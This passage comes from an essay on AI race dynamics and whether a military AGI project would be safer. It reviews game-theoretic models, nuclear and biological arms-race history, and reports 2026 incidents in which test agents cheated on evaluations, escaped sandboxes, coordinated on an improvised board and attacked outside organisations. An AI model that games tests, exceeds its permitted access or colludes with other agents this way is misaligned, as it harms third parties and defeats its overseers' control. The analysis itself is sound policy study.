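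| Gan | Three companies | How much computing power to spend on capability research | High capability and fast progress with too little safety knowledge |

Tan reaches the bleakest conclusion. Let *V* be the value of AGI, *π* the probability that it stays aligned, *D* the cost of ruin to each state, *I* the cost of deployment and *S* the share of the benefits that goes to the loser. The state that deploys first can expect

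(1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*,

and the other state can expect

*SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*.

The ruin term is the same in both lines, so it drops out when a state compares going first with going second, as the catastrophe term did in the comparison of American and Chinese builders at the start. A state prefers to go first once *V* exceeds *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*), but it expects to gain from deploying only if *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)*π*). Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", where a rational state deploys AGI even though it expects to lose by doing so.

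For example, suppose deployment costs 1, the AI has an 80 percent chance of staying aligned, ruin costs 100 and the loser gets nothing. A state will deploy an AGI worth more than 1.25, but deployment has a positive expected payoff only if the AGI is worth more than 26.25. If the cost of ruin doubles to 200, the second threshold rises to 51.25 but the first stays at 1.25, so a worse catastrophe deters no one and widens the range of values at which a state will deploy at an expected loss.

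Each state's confidence in its own caution makes this worse. If a state thinks its AI is more likely to stay aligned than its rival's, its incentive to go first grows by *D* times the difference in probability. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium". A similar effect appears in the opening calculation. If *v* is 0.8 and a US project makes only the American AI riskier, the project is worth at most 3.2 points of added risk when both countries start with a 10 percent disaster risk, but up to 6 points when China's AI carries a 30 percent risk. So a belief that Chinese developers are reckless can justify taking more risk at home, and Chinese officials can reason the same way about Americans.

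The ruin term cancels only because Tan assumes that if one state waits, the other will deploy an equally dangerous AI at the same moment. If the rival is still a year away, waiting gives researchers another year and lowers the danger for everybody. Tan accepts that a leader who can verify this will put safety first. He places the present US-Chinese race inside the suicide region, but without measured values for *V* or *D*. His model describes the last weeks of a close race more convincingly than the years before them.

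Roussel and colleagues let a state choose a pause that makes its own AI safe, and the size of the disaster then matters a great deal. In their model a state that races has a 15 percent chance of disaster if it wins, a figure they base loosely on surveys of AI researchers. Racing also improves its odds of winning. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, and a disaster −*C*. For player *i* the expected value is

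P(*i* wins) × [*sᵢ* − (1 − *sᵢ*)*C*] + P(*i* loses) × [*sⱼ*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *sⱼ*)*C*],

where *s* is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

Their formulas give two thresholds when the states are evenly matched, the winner takes the whole prize and there is little uncertainty about the technology. If *C* is above about 1.6, each state prefers to pause as long as the other does. If *C* is above about 8.9, each prefers to pause even if the other races. These thresholds correspond to a *v* of about 0.6 and 0.9 on the scale of the opening calculation, where a disaster is worth 0. A government with a *v* of 0.4 will race whatever its rival does, while one with a *v* of 0.8 will pause if it trusts the rival to pause too. Doubling the uncertainty about the technology lowers the thresholds for *v* to about 0.4 and 0.7, because a state that is unsure what it takes to win gains less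 by cutting corners.

The model favours a pause by assuming that it removes all the danger and still leaves each state with its full chance of winning the prize, as if the moratorium always ended in a safe superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly fear loss of control, but much of their evidence consists of opinion polls, open letters and safety summits from 2023 and 2024, which don't show what value of *v* presidents have in mind. The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

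Fudenberg and Koh also find that danger can restrain a race. Two companies each choose a speed between zero and one, and safety knowledge advances at a steady speed *g*. Once the leading AI is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster can end both companies' profits at any time. A company's profits grow at rate *α* with its own progress and shrink at rate *β* with its rival's. The outcome depends on the "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would make endless racing as costly as it really is:

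- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the companies race, and they cannot sustain a safe joint pace.
- Between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*, they may either race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects the other to do.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, endless racing stops being an equilibrium, but keeping pace with safety still is one.

If *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is one half, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If *g*, the rate at which safety knowledge advances, rises to 0.9, the boundaries fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain. A higher *β*, meaning stronger rivalry, lowers only the first boundary, which widens the range in which the outcome depends on expectations.

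Tan's paper differs from Fudenberg and Koh's mainly over whether a leader can reduce the danger by slowing down. In Fudenberg and Koh's, it can, because the risk depends on the leading AI and the follower needs time to catch up. Tan's has the rival about to deploy the same AI, so slowing down doesn't help. For most of a race, real leaders can probably reduce the danger by slowing down, but near the end a rival may be so close to deploying the same AI that they no longer can.

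### What if only one side slows down?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for AI companies to pace frontier development, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported him. Gan models how such restraint could affect the transition from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In his model, three racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research and complete the transition in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the share spent on this research at the level best for the three companies together, the transition would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1 percent.

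Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose other inputs himself, so his results are not forecasts. The differences between policies are more informative than the absolute numbers. If every company had to devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety instead of 5 percent, but could still race, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 53.6 percent. Gan therefore expects little from the White House Accord, which provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

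A company that adopts the slower pace alone achieves much less than the common rule, because its rivals slow only part of the way. Companies in this model race because each bears only part of the harm its speed causes, and because each wants to win the commercial prize by arriving first. When Gan removes the contest for the prize before the other cause, over 90 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule disappears, or 69 percent if he starts from a 25 percent chance of catastrophe. Removing the contest second closes less of the gap, and averaging the two orders gives 65 and 44 percent respectively.

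This is probably the best formal support for a centralised project, because a merger would end the contest between American companies. But the merged project would still be competing with China, and its managers would have to choose the slower pace. By Gan's formula, that pace takes 69 months and means cutting capability research from 50 percent of computing power to less than a tenth of 1 percent. A government that adopted the common rule would nearly halt the research, and if it did so alone, it would give up 51 months, far more than any published estimate of the American lead.

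Fudenberg and Koh also consider secrecy, by adding a delay between building a model and revealing it. A longer delay lets a company that cheats build a bigger lead before its rival can respond. When the danger is low, the companies cannot sustain restraint whatever the delay. When it is moderate, they can sustain it only if the delay is short enough, and when it is high, they can sustain it with any delay. A secret military project would lengthen the delay, so it would make restraint harder to sustain when the danger is moderate.

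This seems to contradict the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that knowledge is dangerous, but the teams in their model choose only once and can't respond to what they learn. Over a race that lasts years, a government can watch its rival and slow down when the rival does, so openness is useful. Near the end of the race, the government may have no time to respond, and learning that the rival is close may just cause panic.

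### The case against racing

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing is a mistake even for the likely winner. For most of the argument, they accept their opponents' assumptions that AGI is feasible soon, that it gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage, that national security depends on who gets it, and that some rival is racing or likely to race. By racing, they mean basing nearly every decision about frontier AI on the aim of getting AGI first. A US military project could avoid racing in this sense, but people usually justify such a project by saying it would win the race.

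Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with five things that could go wrong. A misaligned AGI might take over. People who control an obedient one might use it to dominate everyone else, or a frightened rival might start a war to prevent that. Successive disruptions might add up until societies collapse, and competition might lead people to gradually hand over power to AI systems. Solving alignment removes only the first danger. If each of the five had an independent 4 percent chance, the chance of at least one would be more than 18 percent. The dangers may not be independent, however, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that an AI too obedient to take over may be easier for its owners to misuse.

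Several of these dangers need political remedies, such as laws and treaties, and faster AI progress does little to speed up lawmaking. Racing also weakens technical safety work. Much of that work consists of tests that show when a model is becoming too dangerous, and the results are of little use if the developer can't stop without falling behind. If racing doubles the speed of progress, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

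Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then question how much the winner would gain. A very advanced AI might let its owner dominate a country whose AI was 15 levels behind, but not one only a single level behind. Rivals can also copy, steal or sabotage the leader's work, so a lead that large may never appear. This weakens the case for racing, because winning is worth less and losing is less terrible.

They sum up each stage of the argument in a table of payoffs for two countries, and stress that only the ranking of the payoffs matters. The tables are combined here.

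| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | You race alone | You hold back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of those who favour racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| After counting the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The table shows how much the argument depends on its last step. In the third row, racing still never does worse than holding back. Both give 3 if the rival holds back, but racing gives 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Only the extra value of cooperation makes restraint the better reply to restraint. Even then, a country that expects its rival to race should race too. If the numbers measured how much better each outcome is, rather than just ranking them, a country should hold back only if it thought the chance of its rival racing was below two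 thirds.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no rival is certain to race, and that a country makes its rival less likely to race by holding back itself. They don't say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They saw no race to AGI under way in 2025, though, as the previous section explained, it is hard to tell what Beijing intends. They also say that extinction might be much worse than a rival's victory. In that case, the payoff when both countries race could fall below 0, and holding back would then be best whatever the rival did. This is the same case as a *v* above 0.9 in the model by Roussel and colleagues, who include Dung.

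### Can a lead buy safety?

The best reply to *Against racing to AGI* is that a country can race to gain a lead and then use that lead to work on safety. Aschenbrenner makes a version of this argument for his merged project. A country that is a year ahead can slow down safely on its own, while one that is level with its rival can do so only if the rival agrees to slow down too. Armstrong and colleagues' result *s* = Δ / *e* expresses this idea formally. In Gan's model, a company that accepts a six-month delay can cut capability research from 50 to about 19 percent of its computing power, so a company with a six-month lead could make that cut and still finish level.

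The formula also shows how large the lead has to be. Suppose that dropping every precaution would save 12 months and that enmity is 0.6. A leader then needs a lead of 7.2 months to take full precautions. With a lead of four months, it can reach a safety level of only 0.56, which leaves a 44 percent risk of disaster. The relevant enmity is the runner-up's, because it determines how much the runner-up will gamble. If a military project lengthened the American lead from four months to six but raised China's enmity from 0.6 to 0.9, the highest safety level the United States could reach would still be 0.56.

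A longer lead doesn't add to the total time available for research. In a hypothetical case, American companies will reach a dangerous level of capability in 24 months and China in 30. If the Americans stop there, they have six months to study their models before China catches up. A crash project that reaches that level in 18 months has 12 months to study them. In both cases, China reaches the dangerous level after 30 months. The crash project only moves six months of research from the period when models are weak to the period when they are nearly dangerous.

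That could still be a good exchange. Supporters of racing argue that researchers learn most from the models that worry them, and that capable models can do some of the safety research themselves. Racing halves the time for each generation of models, but that matters less if the leader stops at the right moment. The exchange works only if China's date stays the same, however. If the crash project provokes China to start its own, or gives it better models to steal, China might arrive in 24 months instead of 30. The Americans would again have six months with their most capable models, and the world would have six months less to prepare.

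The leader also has to be willing to stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader whose AI is only slightly ahead of safety knowledge may pause and let its follower catch up. A leader far ahead of safety knowledge keeps racing, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up. A country that neglects safety to build a lead may therefore end up least willing to pause. Even a willing leader might not recognise its chance to pause, since analysts' estimates of the US lead differ by months. Tan adds that a follower who sees the leader close to the finish may rush out an unsafe AI in self-defence.

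The formulas of Roussel and colleagues can be used to estimate how pausing changes a leader's chance of winning and the risk of disaster. Suppose the leader's advantage is a third larger than the boost a state gets from racing. If both states race, the leader wins 88 percent of the time and the disaster risk is 15 percent. If the leader pauses while the other state races, the leader wins 62 percent of the time and the disaster risk is about 6 percent. With this lead, pausing makes disaster much less likely but also makes the rival much more likely to win.

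Whether a government would accept that tradeoff depends on *v* again. In this example, a leader with a *v* of 0.7 does better to pause, and one with a *v* of 0.4 does better to keep racing. The officials most eager for a military project are likely those who most fear a Chinese victory, so they probably have a low *v*. They would work hardest to gain a lead and be the least willing to give up any of it for safety.

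## What do earlier military races show?

The race models depend on quantities nobody has measured, such as how much a country minds losing. History at least records what governments did when they believed a rival was about to get a dangerous weapon first. Both sides of the argument cite this history, most often the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs.

### The German bomb

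The American atomic bomb project grew out of fear of Germany. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the German government began a uranium research programme the following April. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, urged Washington to speed up. If the Germans knew what the Americans knew, he wrote, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Compton had no intelligence about German work. He assumed that German physicists were as capable as American ones and that their government would act on their advice.

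He was wrong about the government. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) reports that Hitler decided against a crash programme that same month, because his advisers thought a bomb would take three or four years and come too late for the war. Germany continued with small-scale reactor research.

By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that Germany's atomic work was making no progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that while any doubt remained "we cannot afford to accept it as a final conclusion". In November 1944 the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies to search for German atomic research, captured documents in Strasbourg. The mission's chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, called them "irrefutable documentary evidence" that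 Germany had no atomic weapons (quoted in Quinn 2014, *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*). The first American test was still eight months away, and work continued with Japan as the target.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, was the only scientist known to have left because the German threat had gone. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, then American allies. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve that year. Some colleagues who shared his doubts told him they stayed because they were curious about the science, because the bomb might save American lives in the war with Japan, or because leaving would hurt their careers. He thought most of the others were content to let someone else decide how to use their work. Security officers forbade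 him to discuss his reasons with anyone.

The Bulletin's article warns against false races but accepts that the scientists were right to urge a crash programme in 1942, given what they knew. The project's later course is harder to defend as a response to Germany. Groves wanted proof that no German bomb existed, and intelligence can rarely prove that something does not exist. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues that mistaken beliefs about German and Soviet progress made the project more willing to take risks, and recommends that a government AGI project spend heavily on learning how far China has really got. That is sensible, but Groves did not slow down even when he had fairly good intelligence by 1944.

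### Could the bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a fission bomb might get hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If fusion released energy faster than the burning air lost it, the fire would spread around the planet and end life on Earth. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became director of Los Alamos, travelled to Michigan to consult Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, later head of the laboratory's theoretical division, found unjustified assumptions in Teller's figures. "I didn't believe it from the first minute," he said in a 1982 interview quoted in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*.

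Teller and two colleagues, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, worked through the problem in more detail. They compared the energy that fusion would add to a region of hot air with the energy the region would lose as radiation. The reaction dies out as long as losses exceed gains. On deliberately pessimistic assumptions, losses were always at least about 1.6 times gains, and the ratio was that low only at temperatures no planned bomb could reach. The physicists had satisfied themselves that the reaction would die out before the first test in July 1945, although the surviving report dates from 1946. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the report's finding that no self-propagating chain of reactions was likely "whatever the temperature". The physicists still considered further work highly desirable. The government kept the report secret until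 1973.

Supporters of a military project can fairly cite this episode, because physicists at a secret laboratory noticed an extreme danger and checked it in the middle of a war, with a rival supposedly close behind. But they could use equations for the energy of hot nitrogen, and nothing similar exists for checking whether a new AI will stay under control. Good physicists also make mistakes. In March 1954, American designers expected a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium, and the fallout sickened islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

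Compton had raised the loudest alarm about Germany, but he later wrote that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed him in 1959 and reported that he would have stopped the work if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been more than about three in a million. In the previous section's formula, *v* is the worth of a rival's victory when an American one is worth 1. If the project raised the chance of winning from 0.70 to 0.85 and there was otherwise no disaster risk, Compton's limit implies a *v* of about 0.99998. The 15 percent disaster risk that Roussel and colleagues assume for a racing state is 50,000 times his limit.

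### Spies and the Soviet bomb

Physicists began keeping fission research secret before the army did. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes how Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, persuaded colleagues to withhold results. American measurements showed that pure graphite worked well in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements but wrongly concluded that graphite was unsuitable, and they never saw the American figures that would have corrected the error. They relied instead on scarce heavy water from Norway, and Allied saboteurs attacked the supply.

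Secrecy worked much less well against the Soviet Union. In 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing papers on fission. He guessed why and wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. Theodore Hall, an American physicist still in his teens, independently passed on secrets too. Security officers at Los Alamos missed Fuchs but compiled a thick file accusing Rotblat, another member of the British team, of spying for the Soviets. They had to admit that the file was worthless.

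The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb on 29 August 1949. Historians usually estimate that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two. In a University of Maryland dissertation on atomic intelligence, Houghton finds that the test came almost four years earlier than American experts had expected, although American intelligence had judged the German atomic programme correctly in 1944.

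*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, the philosopher Toby Ord concludes that even with security as tight as that at Los Alamos, the main ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind. Ord therefore rejects plans that leave safety research until advanced AI is almost built. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's idea of gaining a lead and then using it to work on safety. A supporter could reply that the American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, several times longer than any current estimate of the US lead over China in AI.

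The United States' monopoly on nuclear weapons did not give it a decisive strategic advantage over the Soviet Union. It had only nine bombs in 1946 and about fifty in 1948, and its leaders were unwilling to start a preventive war. Stalin consolidated his hold on eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin despite the monopoly. A far larger arsenal might have given the United States more control over its rival.

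### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American plan for international control of nuclear energy. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines to reactors. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union proposed that the United States destroy its bombs first. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan never took effect.

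Each side in the AI argument explains the failure differently. Townhall's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (2026), an opinion article by a former US nuclear officer, argues that "the first mover would not surrender superiority on a promise". It warns against asking the United States to freeze AI development while China continues. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who think the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. Both explanations can be true, since each government wanted the other to take the first risk. Zaidi and Dafoe, whom Hatz also cites, add secrecy and domestic politics to the causes.

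The Baruch Plan is the nearest precedent for Aschenbrenner's hope that the United States will win the AI race and then offer other countries a share of the benefits. The United States made such an offer in 1946, when it led in nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union went on building a bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues observe that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only after the two superpowers could each destroy the other. This one failure doesn't show whether Stalin would have accepted a fairer offer, or any offer at all.

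### The missile gap

By the late 1950s many American experts believed the Soviet Union was well ahead in intercontinental missiles. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. Daniel Ellsberg, who advised the Pentagon on nuclear war plans, later wrote that the 1961 intelligence estimate counted four such Soviet missiles against about forty American ones. The declassified estimate from that September gives 10 to 25 Soviet launchers, which still put the United States ahead.

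The false estimates were partly self-serving. The Air Force, which would operate the new missiles, gave some of the highest figures, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists notes that officials sidelined doubts from the Army and Navy. Even after better evidence led Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, to tell reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap, the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In October 1961, an American official publicly described the Soviet weakness, which gave Khrushchev a stronger motive to put shorter-range missiles in Cuba. Many historians count that weakness among his reasons for doing so in 1962.

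Rendall and colleagues compare today's warnings about China with the missile gap, the mistaken US belief that the Soviet Union had more missiles. But analysts in 1960 had to guess at missiles they couldn't see, whereas NIST can download a released Chinese model and test it. Analysts could now make a comparable error only about a Chinese system that hasn't been released.

### A treaty partner that cheated

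Supporters of a US project have a strong example in the Soviet biological weapons programme. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned them but included no inspections. Soviet leaders then secretly expanded their programme, largely through Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. American officials suspected violations but did not grasp the scale until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the work had continued.

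The Soviet Union's conduct is clear evidence that a rival may sign an agreement, watch the United States comply and continue the work it agreed to stop. AI research would probably be easier to hide than missile silos, though not if it needs enormous data centres. Anyone who recommends restraint has to explain how it would work against a rival that behaves the same way.

The Soviet biological weapons case gives less support to building the weapon. The United States did not restart its own biological weapons programme, and the Soviet one never gave Moscow a decisive advantage. Its known victims were Soviet citizens. In April 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax that killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed bad meat. Ken Alibek, deputy head of the Soviet weapons agency Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were running a secret programme too,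 until he toured their former facilities in 1991. He had justified his work by arguing that the rival was building the same weapon, as Americans now argue about China and AI.

### The nuclear navy and the near-accidents

The US Navy offers the best evidence that a military organisation can handle a dangerous technology safely. Its first nuclear submarine, *Nautilus*, first sailed under nuclear power in January 1955. By the navy's count, its reactors have since run for more than 7,000 years in total without a reactor accident. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led the programme for about three decades, interviewed officers himself and built a prototype reactor on land first. He also held positions in both the navy and the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which gave him unusual power to refuse a ship he thought unsafe. The navy lost the nuclear submarines *Thresher* in 1963 and *Scorpion* in 1968,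 but neither loss appears to have begun with a reactor accident.

Competition with the Soviet Union did not ruin this record. The Soviet navy, which was trying to catch up, did much worse. In July 1961 the reactor of its submarine K-19 lost its coolant, and eight of the crew died of radiation within weeks. A supporter of an American military project could conclude that it would have a lower *p*, the probability of losing control, than a hostile state's. But American military control did not guarantee safety. In January 1961 the Army's small SL-1 reactor in Idaho exploded and killed its three operators after one of them pulled a control rod too far out.

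In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested two theories against the records of American nuclear weapons. The first is that organisations can prevent serious accidents if they make safety a priority, add backup systems and learn from mistakes. The second, from the sociologist Charles Perrow, is that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and too quickly for anyone to intervene. Sagan expected the record to favour the first theory because the United States had never had an accidental nuclear detonation.

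The nuclear arms race involved a long series of near-accidents, many of them during the Cuban missile crisis. On the night of 25 October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring made the alarm sound as the signal for war, and pilots ran to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons before an officer drove onto the runway and stopped them. Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey mistakenly reported a missile launch from Cuba because someone had loaded a test tape just as a satellite came over the horizon.

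Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the evidence better. Some safety measures had created danger, as the alarm at Duluth did. Officers also had reasons to hide or play down their mistakes, so the organisation learned little from them.

Much of the difference in safety between Rickover's reactors and the bombers Sagan studied comes from their tasks. A submarine captain could usually shut down a doubtful reactor and wait. The nuclear forces had to be ready to fire within minutes, and every added precaution slowed their response. A project racing to deploy AI before China does would face the same pressure for speed as the nuclear forces, even if it copied Rickover's methods.

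### Is AI like a nuclear weapon?

All of these comparisons assume that AI resembles nuclear technology in relevant ways. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, and that command and control, safety and the Manhattan Project label all need closer study. Gibbons finds the analogy useful in one respect. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can similarly decide alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions. But a launch kills directly within about half an hour, whereas a released model causes harm later, when people misuse it. A secret military project might avoid public release, but it would put the AI under the same president who already controls the nuclear weapons.

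Four differences affect the case for a military project:

- **Private ownership:** The government created the bomb programme and owned its factories. Companies own today's frontier models, so a military project would have to take over or hire an industry that already exists.
- **Copying:** After Fuchs passed on the design, the Soviet Union still needed years to produce plutonium. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it straight away on enough chips, so a four-year monopoly is much less likely.
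- **Civilian use:** The bomb had one purpose. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that AGI will be useful in so many fields that the country that applies it best will gain the most. Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. Secrecy would cost far more than it did in 1945, because it would keep AGI from most of the people who could use it.
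- **Independent action:** A bomb can't form plans, behave differently when nobody is watching or escape its makers' control, as an AI might.

The first difference makes a centralised project harder to organise, and the second and third make winning less decisive. The fourth makes hurrying more dangerous. An accident with a bomb could kill a great many people, but an AI system might also resist attempts to clean up afterwards.

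The public mood differs too. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian report on an essay in Foreign Affairs, notes that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima to make the danger undeniable. Governments considered the Baruch Plan after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but they would have to accept restrictions on AI based largely on forecasts and on incidents that have so far caused limited damage.

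Hatz thinks the analogy can be useful despite such differences, because a policy that fails for AI can be as informative as one that works. For example, nuclear inspectors could not count copies of a program the way they count uranium, so many researchers now want to track chips instead.

### How much can a few cases prove?

A single case can show that something is possible, but how often it happens is much harder to infer. The navy's record shows that the armed forces can run a dangerous technology safely, and the Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a rival may continue when the United States stops. The Manhattan Project and the missile buildup both show that a programme can continue after the fear that started it has gone.

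| Rival programme | What American officials feared or expected | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| German atomic bomb | Perhaps ready in 1943 | Germany had no crash programme |
| Soviet atomic bomb | Most likely in 1953 | The first test came in August 1949 |
| Soviet intercontinental missiles | More than the United States had | Far fewer |
| Soviet biological weapons after 1972 | Some violations | A huge secret programme |

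American officials overestimated the rival twice and underestimated it twice. Even if these four cases were a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true share of overestimates would run from about 7 to 93 percent. They aren't random, because people remember them for how wrong the estimates were. History therefore gives no more support to the claim that threats usually turn out to be exaggerated than to the claim that the United States is usually caught by surprise.

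The errors in estimates from earlier races are a reason to be less sure of the American lead in AI. The estimate of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb was off by almost four years. If the typical error today were two years and the expected American lead six months, China would have a 40 percent chance of finishing first, compared with 23 percent if the typical error were eight months. Public testing of Chinese models should keep the real error well below two years, unless China has a large secret project.

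The navy's record gives a more precise estimate, but only for reactors. If a system has run for *n* periods without an accident, the risk per period is probably below 3/*n*, again at 95 percent confidence. For 7,000 reactor-years, that limit is about one in 2,300 per reactor per year. An AI project might train only ten generations of models before it reached superintelligence. Ten generations without a disaster would show only that the risk per generation was probably below about 26 percent, and the last generation would be the most dangerous.

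We also cannot know from history what would have happened without the Manhattan Project. The Bulletin's article argues that the Soviet Union could not have built its bomb so quickly without American secrets to steal. A supporter could answer that Stalin would have got a bomb eventually, and might have been the only leader to have one. Tooze (2026), in *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, adds that people tend to pick historical analogies with reassuring endings, such as a nuclear arms race that the superpowers survived. If one of Sagan's near-accidents had started a nuclear war, few historians would have survived to write about it, so the historical record probably makes past races look safer than they were.

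## Would a military project keep control of its own AI?

Premise 3 of the argument for a military project is that whoever builds advanced AI can keep it under control. No military is publicly known to have built a frontier model, so the useful comparison is with the companies that build them now. In 2026, agents belonging to several of those companies escaped their restrictions. A military project could remove some of the causes of these escapes but would share others. The rules most likely to make the project safer would also slow it down, which conflicts with its purpose of building advanced AI first.

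### What went wrong at the private developers

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. In July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents had fewer safeguards than its public products and were taking a test of hacking skill on computers that were supposed to be sealed off. They reached the internet, shared discoveries on an improvised message board and attacked outside companies in search of answers to the test. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on the board and about 700 joined the attack.

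No human told the agents to do this. OpenAI found that agents had cheated in increasingly complex ways during a training run that contributed to the model, and that training had then reinforced the cheating. The test also gave the agents no good way to give up. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 tasks, 22 percent of the total, made up 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the board during the attack. Most agents already had the right answer by cheating, but believed the scoring system would also check how they got it. It didn't, so they gained nothing from the break-in.

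Some agents noticed that they might be breaking the rules. One wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", then weighed this against the goal of finding a solution. When another agent hesitated, a third posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. A model's written reasoning doesn't always show why it acts, but these notes suggest that the agents weren't simply ignorant of the rules.

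OpenAI's staff were slow to understand what was happening. An agent first gained unauthorised internet access on 26 May, and within days an internal team noticed such access and activity on the board. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know what that activity meant. Their repairs happened to wipe the board, but the agents soon built another. The alert that exposed the affair came on 19 July, 54 days after the first access and three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

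Other developers had similar trouble. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites incident reports from OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to earn rewards. In September, weeks after OpenAI promised stronger safeguards, another of its agents got past network restrictions during a training run. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped the run and paused other work with its most capable models.

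The *International AI Safety Report 2026* would not count the Hugging Face attack as a loss of control, because OpenAI could still stop the agents and quarantine the model's weights. But the methods developers use to keep control did fail, even with models far short of superintelligence.

### What a military project might do better

Unlike a company, a military project doesn't have to release products to earn money. That would help with some failures, but probably not with this one. Most of the attack was carried out by a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and was testing to find out what safeguards such models need. A military laboratory would have to run similar tests.

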